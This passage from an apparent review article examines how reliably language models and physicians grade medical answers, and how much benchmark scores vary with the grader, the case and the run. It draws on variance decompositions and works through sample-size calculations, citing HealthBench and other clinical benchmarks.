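| The groups differ | 6 | 6 |
| F1 for "met" | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0.80 | 0 |
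| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Macro-F1, computed over all of a tested model's cases, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models, with a mean of 0.772. The low values came mostly from a tail of cases with poor agreement. The share of cases below 0.6 was 5.3% to 6.5% for the three tested models with the highest agreement and more than 28% for the two with the lowest, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The physicians' verdicts are therefore much less dependable on a minority of cases than the average of 0.77 suggests. Some of these cases may have low values because of how agreement is calculated, since case B is among them even though physicians disagreed no more on it than on case A. Team size may also explain the difference between tested models. The second group assigned between 21 and 31 physicians to the four models with the highest agreement, but only 4 to 12 to each of the other seven. One unusual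 physician has more influence in a small team, so the low values may reflect who graded the answers as much as how the answers were written.

The benchmark's main grader, GPT-5.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against the other, about as high as the physicians' agreement with each other. But it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A second grader, trained on physicians' decisions, agreed with them better (0.844 and 0.808). The two graders' top five models still had four in common.

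GPT-5.1's strictness matters more for the benchmark's main score, which gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria. The researchers chose 10 because physicians' answers met about that many when other physicians graded them. But GPT-5.1 grades the tested models, and an answer that it credits with 10 criteria would get about 14 from physicians. The threshold is therefore stricter for the models than it was for the physicians.

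### Disagreements that gather in some criteria

Agreement also depends on the criterion being graded. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, a model grader agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more than a resident did on accuracy (kappa 0.79 versus 0.66) but less on completeness (0.44 versus 0.57). In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader that sorted replies to surgical patients into four defined categories reached a kappa of 0.85 with physicians.

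Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared grading by six language models with grading by expert panels on German hospital documents. For the two sets of summaries that the models rated on scales, their agreement with the experts varied much more across criteria than across models. For example, all six models were close to the experts on whether a nursing summary was well organised, but none agreed well with them on whether it was accurate.

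When Pakull and colleagues replaced the experts with one of the better graders, 57.2% of the ratings changed. The errors mostly ran in one direction, so they do not cancel over many documents. The grader rated discharge reports as more succinct than the experts did in nearly every case, by 1.3 points on average, and rated nursing summaries as less thorough by about one point. The direction could also change with the type of document, as the grader overrated the usefulness of reports and underrated that of nursing summaries.

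Pakull and colleagues also conclude in their audit that model graders diverge most from experts where the experts are unanimous, but this result depends on their measure, which compares the spread of the graders' ratings with the spread of the experts' ratings. If all the experts choose 4, any other rating counts as a large divergence, whereas if the experts are split, almost any rating falls within their range. By average error, the graders came slightly closer to the experts on unanimous items than on the others.

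A few contested criteria can change a ranking. Gumus (2026) graded answers to 65 questions about the evidence for treatments in *EvidenceAgentBench*. Two model graders from different families agreed on 94% of criterion decisions. Most of their disagreement concerned one criterion, which deducts 4 points for citing an irrelevant source. Each question has only 10 to 12 positive points, so one such decision changes a score by a third or more. Changing the grader changed the order of the tested models. Physicians had not yet reviewed the criteria, so it is unknown which grader was right. Gumus also cites a benchmark of health conversations with adolescents, in which replacing the grader changed the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points.

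### Clearer criteria and missing criteria

If disagreement shows that a criterion is ambiguous, rewriting the criterion should improve agreement. Han and Kim found no such improvement on HealthBench, and they also tried the procedure on ratings of news summaries and casual conversations. A model rewrote the most contested parts of each rubric and, as a control, an equal number of other parts.

The procedure worked only for the news summaries, where agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069 and the control edits produced almost none of that gain. The graders' rank correlation with the human experts barely changed (−0.007, confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On all three datasets, the graders agreed slightly less with people after the targeted edits than after the control edits, although each difference could be chance. The models evidently converged on an interpretation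 of the rubric that was no closer to the human one.

A rubric can also fail because none of its criteria cover the error in an answer. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant one medical error in an otherwise unchanged answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason not to give a drug. They graded both versions on the same rubric. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked 117 pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

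On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, both versions most often received the same score. The proportion of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, was 0.599 on HealthBench, compared with 0.5 by chance. It was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven. Clinicians all agreed that errors in doses and numerical thresholds mattered, but these were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often. Advice to wait when a patient needed care was easier to catch because rubric writers often anticipate it.

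Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs with two other models, and ties remained the most common result with each. A stronger grader therefore does not solve the problem, and neither would a physician who applied the same rubric faithfully. In a separate test on correct and false answers to medical questions, the choice of grader mattered a great deal when the rubric was generic, but less when the criteria named the facts to check, because the grader no longer had to supply them.

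Searching the medical literature for each claim found most of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

### Why repeating one prompt is not enough

Researchers often support a model grader by running it several times and reporting that its scores hardly change. This check doesn't measure how much scores vary with the choice of model or the wording of the instructions, as Kishore (2026) shows in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial that uses simulated ratings of 120 short texts written by language learners. Three models each rate every text five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. Each combination of model and wording looks highly consistent, with an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94 across its five runs.

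The variance components that affect the ranking of the texts are:

| Source | Component |
|---|---|
| Texts | 1.089 |
| Text by wording | 0.052 |
| Text by model | 0.154 |
| Text by wording by model | 0.072 |
| Run-to-run variation and error | 0.108 |

Repeated runs of one wording on one model share the middle three components, so the check counts them as real differences between texts and gives (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475 = 0.93. A researcher who wants scores that would hold for other models and wordings has to count those three components as error, which gives 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74.

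This is a new form of the flaw that Kreiter and Bergus found in single-sitting examinations, which lacked a second occasion. Here, researchers repeat only the occasion.

More runs reduce only the last component. Five runs raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.80. Three models with one run each give 0.87 and cost less than five runs of one model. Two wordings on two models give 0.88. The data are artificial, so these figures illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real graders behave.

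### Depression ratings that depend on the grader

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, applied such a design to real interviews with 189 participants. The participants talked to an animated interviewer and filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression for a total of 0 to 24, where 10 or more is a positive screen. Language models read the transcripts and rated the same eight symptoms.

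The variance analysis crossed 11 models with five wordings of the request, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript. The answer formats were the digits 0 to 3, the letters A to D, and the same letters in reverse order. One version of the transcript contained only the participant's words, and the other contained the whole conversation. Every participant received a rating from each of the 330 combinations.

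| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Participants | 10.5% |
| Models | 30.0% |
| Model by format | 15.8% |
| Participant by model | 8.1% |
| Other sources that involve the participant | about 12% |
| Other sources that involve only the grader's set-up | about 23% |

The choice of model accounts for nearly three times as much variance as stable differences between participants. Teachers' ratings of students on hospital wards also depended more on the teacher than on the student, but by a smaller margin. On HealthBench, the physician graders accounted for only 2.4% of the variance. The tasks differ, though, because HealthBench's physicians judged whether an answer met a written statement, while Lin's models rated severity from a conversation.

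The index of dependability, which counts harshness as error, is 0.11 for one model with one wording, format and transcript version. If only the order of the participants matters, harshness no longer counts as error, and the table implies a coefficient of 10.5/31, or about 0.34. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raises dependability only to 0.53. This reduces the models' harshness term to 30.0/11, or 2.7 points. Much of the remaining error must therefore come from the wordings and formats, because there are only a few of them to average over.

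Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked the participants almost equally well, but with a screening cut-off of 10, Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral would flag 80. Pairs of set-ups that passed a common standard of accuracy gave opposite decisions for 40% of participants on average. Nearly all of that disagreement came from differences in how many people they flagged.

Harshness is fairly easy to correct. Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to choose a separate cut-off for each set-up, which raised accuracy on the other participants from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement between set-ups to 20%. The remaining disagreement arose because some set-ups ranked the participants differently, which changing the cut-offs cannot fix.

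The results also held in 86 new interviews, where participants accounted for 13.0% of the variance and models for 26.2%. They may not hold for the best current models, because Lin's models had at most 21 billion parameters, several were far smaller, and they answered without writing out their reasoning. The larger ones ranked participants better but still differed widely in how many they flagged. The share of variance due to models also depends on which models the researcher includes, and a set this varied makes it large. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we cannot tell from this study whether people would have agreed better.

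### More cases or more graders

Benchmarks usually compare the average scores of tested models, so the object of measurement is the tested model. If the same graders mark all the models, general harshness cancels out, and two sources of error remain. A model does better on some cases than on others, and a grader may favour one model's style. Suppose that the first has a variance of 400 on a 100-point scale and the second a variance of 9. The standard error of a model's average is then

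√(400 / number of cases + 9 / number of graders)

| | 1 grader | 3 graders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 7.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 cases | 3.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 cases | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |

With ten cases, adding graders barely reduces the error, while doubling the number of cases would cut it to 5.4 points. With 1,000 cases, adding more cases can't bring the error below 3 points, but adding two graders brings it to 1.8. The student electrocardiogram examination, in which adding tracings helped more than adding graders, resembles the top row. Large benchmarks graded by one model are closer to the bottom row, although the grader's variance is rarely known.

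When a verdict concerns a single answer or patient, only adding graders can make it more reliable, because there are no other cases to average over. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, language models judged whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts. A jury of ten agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, more than any single model did and more than a single physician (0.67). In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) found that combining human and model ratings of essays in Chinese made the scores more reliable, though human raters were more reliable than the models. But averaging removes only the errors that graders do not share, and a jury of models did not help Pakull and colleagues.

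In Kishore's simulation, length raised every model's scores more than it raised the human raters' scores. Scores averaged over three models and four wordings had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings, but the bias was not apparent from either figure. Because the bias was common to all the models, the analysis counted part of it as real differences between texts, and adding more texts or models would not have removed it. It showed only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text.

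## Language models as examinees on medical cases

When researchers test language models on medical cases, the models are the examinees, and the aim is to tell them apart. Case specificity would mean that a model that does well on a chest pain case is hardly more likely than other models to do well on a gout case. This is easier to test with models than with clinicians, because a resident who meets the same patient twice may remember the first visit, whereas a model normally starts each attempt with no memory of the last one. Researchers can also easily run more attempts with a model.

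### Models by cases by runs

A run is one attempt by one model at one case. If every model answers every case several times, each score splits into five parts:

score = grand mean + model + case + model-by-case + run-to-run error

Suppose that two invented models each attempt two cases ten times.

| | Chest pain | Gout |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 correct | 0 correct |
| Model B | 5 correct | 5 correct |

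Suppose model A always gets a chest pain case right and a gout case wrong, while model B gets each case right half the time. Both average 50%. With a single run per case, B has a one-in-four chance of getting the chest pain right and the gout wrong, which would make it look identical to A. A medical examination taken once therefore cannot distinguish A's lasting weakness on the gout case (a model-by-case effect) from B's inconsistency (run-to-run error), but ten runs per case can.

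Repeated runs measure a model's consistency only if the model generates a new response each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had language models grade the same answers three times and found that 99.8% of the repeat gradings were initially byte-for-byte identical, because the service relaying the requests had stored the first response and was returning it again. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent, and the same fault would hide run-to-run error in models that answer cases.

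### Partial decompositions in medicine

No study of medical cases appears to have published a full breakdown of score variance by model, case, model-case interaction and run, but several have measured parts of it.

The largest of these studies by number of cases, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), gave ten models the records of 300 patients from a Johannesburg hospital. Specialist panels supplied the reference diagnoses, and a jury of three language models scored the answers. The ten average scores lay within 15% of one another. GPT-5.1 had the best average but beat its closest rival on only 52% of cases, so its advantage was not consistent across cases. Models tended to do well on the same cases, especially models from the same company, though the correlations were well below 1. Each model answered each case only once, so the changes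 in ranking from case to case could reflect lasting differences between models or luck.

*Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control* reports variance components for three models' answers to 30 scenarios. The scenario accounted for less than 3% of the variance, the human evaluators for 30% to 48%, and the residual for 51% to 69%. As in the Korean examination, the small scenario share means only that the scenarios were about equally hard. Any tendency of one model to do better on particular scenarios is included in the residual.

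*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found that the choice of model explained 18% to 37% of the variance in performance at extracting facts from medical reports, compared with only 2.6% for residents in the Belgian examination. The range of model sizes, from tiny to large, inflates the models' share.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated health-record system, where the model looks up patient data and places orders. The pass-or-fail verdict changed between identical runs in 10% to 42% of tasks, depending on the model and its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

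The models' orders changed between runs more often than their pass/fail results did. At the higher temperature, the 8-billion-parameter model placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of those tasks, the runs differed in the code, value or dose recorded. In 22 of the 43, every run failed, so pass/fail scoring would have shown perfect consistency. These models are far weaker than the best ones, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that the rates generalise.

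### Decompositions on general benchmarks

The fullest analysis outside medicine is *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), which ran 12 models 30 times on six sets of tasks, including code, science problems and sonnets. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6% of the variance, so the models showed almost no equivalent of a resident's bad day. The largest identified sources were item difficulty and the interactions of models with tasks and items. Another 26.7% was unexplained, most of it probably variation between a model's attempts at the same item, since the analysis already accounted for item difficulty and for how each model did on each item.

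*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, separately estimated the interaction between agent and scenario, meaning the extent to which some scenarios were harder for one agent than for another. This interaction accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance (median 11%) across 22 combinations of subject area and measure, and was statistically significant in all of them.

Other studies measure how consistent a single model is from run to run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times each, with two versions of the prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median ICC for problems was 0.744, so about three quarters of the variance in one model's results came from differences between problems. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic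 Evaluations*, found ICCs for questions of 0.50 to 0.71 on a reasoning and retrieval test and 0.30 to 0.77 on a test of agents.

These ICCs do not show that models are much steadier than the residents who met the same disease twice, whose kappa was 0.12. Difficulty can raise an ICC for problems within one model, because a problem that nobody can solve produces five identical failures. It could not raise the residents' kappa in this way, because that kappa compared residents with one another.

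A figure that is comparable with the early clinical research can be worked out from Anand's results. He treated 42 combinations of model and prompt as the examinees and had nine language models grade their answers to general chat questions. On the question set MT-Bench, the generalizability coefficient with one grader was 0.463 for 30 questions and 0.600 for an unlimited number. If V(model) is 1, the unlimited test has an error of 1/0.600 − 1 = 0.67, all of it from the grader favouring some models. The 30-question test has an error of 1.16, so the questions contribute 0.49, or about 14.8 for a single question. The expected correlation between models' scores on two questions from the same grader is therefore

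(1 + 0.67) / (1 + 0.67 + 14.8) = 0.10

The same calculation gives 0.10 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.31 for Arena-Hard, two other sets of chat questions. Norman's range for clinicians was 0.1 to 0.3. On this evidence, success on one question predicts success on the next about as poorly for models as for clinicians.

As with clinicians, such correlations reflect both lasting strengths and random variation in single answers, and they depend on which examinees are tested. The 42 combinations included models from 2024 as well as the newest. When Anand kept only ten of the newest models, the share of the variance due to differences between models fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of his four question sets.

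Models can keep the same ranking even when their scores differ greatly between cases. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, all 11 models scored 8 to 14 points lower on the harder half of the conversations, but their order stayed the same. The harder conversations were harder for every model, just as the rash was hard for Ana, Ben and Cara. This result is a weak test of case specificity, though, because averaging over half the conversations hides reversals on individual ones.

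### The worst of several attempts

An average score does not show how bad a model's occasional bad answers are, so HealthBench also has a worst-of-k score. This is the expected lowest score among k answers from the same model to the same conversation, averaged over all conversations.

Suppose two models each pass 90% of cases on average. Model C has a 90% chance of passing any case on any attempt, while Model D always passes the same 90% of cases and always fails the rest. Model C's worst-of-4 score is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and its worst-of-16 score is 0.19. Model D scores 0.90 however many attempts it makes.

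The drop from the average score to the worst-of-k score thus measures run-to-run error. It barely reflects case specificity, since D has a severe and permanent weakness but its score does not drop. The two faults also need different remedies. Asking C three times and taking the majority verdict raises its pass rate from 90% to 97%, but repeating the question does not help D.

Worst-of-k scores can only fall as k rises, so they are comparable only at the same k. Grader errors also lower them, because the lowest of 16 scores is disproportionately likely to come from an answer the grader marked too harshly. This makes the model look less reliable than it is.

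### Physicians and models on the same cases

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, allows a direct comparison with physicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which a model has to write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Physicians from the matching specialty also wrote replies, with access to the web and no time limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

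| Respondent | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

Newer models have come out since, so the table probably understates what models can do in late 2026.

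OpenAI's choice of cases probably worked against the models. About a third came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. If "hardest" meant hardest for models, physicians would look relatively better on these cases than on ordinary ones. The scoring may have favored the models if the physicians wrote short replies, although the benchmark's adjustment for length should limit this. OpenAI also built the test and entered its own models. The gap between GPT-5.4 alone and GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' product was 10.9 points, larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and the physicians, so a score reflects the whole set-up and not only the model.

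Averages also don't show whether physicians and models fail on the same cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the physicians both score 44, but they could be losing points on the same conversations or on entirely different ones. If the conversations differ, a physician who consulted the model could gain a lot. Finding out requires the scores for each case.

Other comparisons with physicians have come out differently. In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write the doctor's next reply in 5,620 real consultations from a Chinese online hospital, which covered 64 departments and included patients' photographs and reports. The best models met at least as many of the desirable criteria as the treating physicians, but they made more of the listed errors and scored lower overall. The physicians had some advantages, because a language model drafted each set of criteria from the physician's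 actual reply before other physicians revised it, and the criteria included a length limit like the one the physicians had worked under.

In the Johannesburg study, by contrast, the diagnoses recorded on the ward were better than GPT-5.1's on at most 18% of cases. The ward doctors worked under normal hospital conditions, and Bassett and colleagues had picked 161 of the 300 cases because the models' diagnoses differed from the ward's.

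*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the weaker models of early 2025. The models generally beat general practitioners on multiple-choice questions but did worse on written cases, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, performed about as well as practitioners with less than five years' experience.

### Spread across departments, cases and languages

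Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest sign of uneven strengths among medical models in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They tested ten models on 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 852 written scenarios and 365 real laboratory reports. The models scored almost the same on the multiple-choice questions (0.975 to 0.997), but their scores ranged from 0.292 to 0.658 on the scenarios and from 0.182 to 0.447 on the laboratory reports.

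The models' ranking on the scenarios barely matched their ranking on the reports (rank correlation 0.19). With ten models the confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the true agreement could be good or non-existent. The results by topic are more informative. Five different models had the top score in at least one of the 13 categories of laboratory report. On the 41 reports about kidney disease, scores ranged from 0.121 to 0.772. Baichuan-M4 had the highest score there but averaged only 0.374 over all the reports. Even if the standard deviation between cases were 0.5, a 41-case average would have a standard error of about 0.08, so chance in the selection of cases cannot explain a gap of 0.65. On the written scenarios, obstetrics and gynaecology was the worst department for every model except Baichuan-M4.

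This is specificity by topic, which fits the knowledge explanation better than most of the clinical evidence does. A company can train a model heavily on one field's guidelines. These results do not show whether a model is equally uneven between two patients with the same kidney disease.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026), differences between cases were largely the same for all the models. The 32 models worked through 20 cases of blood cancer in three rounds, asking for test results as they went, and their overall accuracy ranged from 40% to 68%. Sometimes a diagnosis that was correct in the first round no longer earned full marks in the third. This happened to none of 30 models on one case, but to 26 of 29 on another and 18 of 19 on a third. Usually the model still named the right broad disease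 but missed the exact subtype that the later results indicated. Such cases are hard for nearly every model, so they lower scores without changing the ranking much.

The language of a case can affect some models more than others. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 180 cases in French and English, and two physicians marked each answer out of 18. Four models did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average. OpenAI's o3 showed no significant gap (0.08 points), but its median score was the full 18 in both languages, so a gap would have been hard to detect. Using the same cases in both languages controls for difficulty, but each model answered only once per case in each language, so the results still include run-to-run error. *Language-Specific Differences in Large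 Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compares English and Polish on 30 cases, has the same limitation for most of its models.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The standard error of a model's average score is the standard deviation of its scores across cases divided by the square root of the number of cases. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error is 0.030 for 100 cases, 0.013 for the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional and 0.004 for the 5,000 conversations of HealthBench. In Li and colleagues' results, the standard deviation was lower, from 0.16 to 0.20, for four of their models on written cases, but it can reach 0.50 for pass-or-fail marks.

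Comparing two models takes fewer cases if both answer the same ones. A hard case lowers both scores, so its difficulty drops out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. How much drops out depends on r, the correlation between the two models' scores across the cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level, a benchmark needs about

cases = 7.84 × 2 × 0.30² × (1 − r) / gap²

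where 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal curve for that significance level and that chance of detection. The correlations in the table are assumed too.

| True gap between models | Different cases (for each model) | Same cases, r = 0.5 | Same cases, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 140 | 70 | 30 |
| 5 points | 560 | 280 | 110 |
| 2 points | 3,500 | 1,800 | 700 |
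| 1 point | 14,000 | 7,100 | 2,800 |

On these assumptions, 525 shared cases are enough to detect a gap of about four points at r = 0.5. GPT-5.4's lead of 4.4 points over the physicians on HealthBench Professional is therefore probably real for cases of that kind, but its lead of 1.1 points over Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 99 programming problems, where 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable even after five runs per problem.

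Adding cases improves an estimate of one model's average more than repeating runs does. If the median ICC of 0.744 from the programming problems also held for medical cases, five runs of 100 cases would reduce the standard error from 0.030 to 0.027, while one run of 500 cases would reduce it to 0.013. Repeated runs help more when comparing models on the same cases, because case difficulty cancels out and run-to-run error accounts for more of the remaining variance. With the same ICC and r = 0.5, five runs shrink the standard error of the gap between two models by 23%, compared with 11% for a single model's average. Only more cases can reduce the model-by-case variation's contribution to the error.
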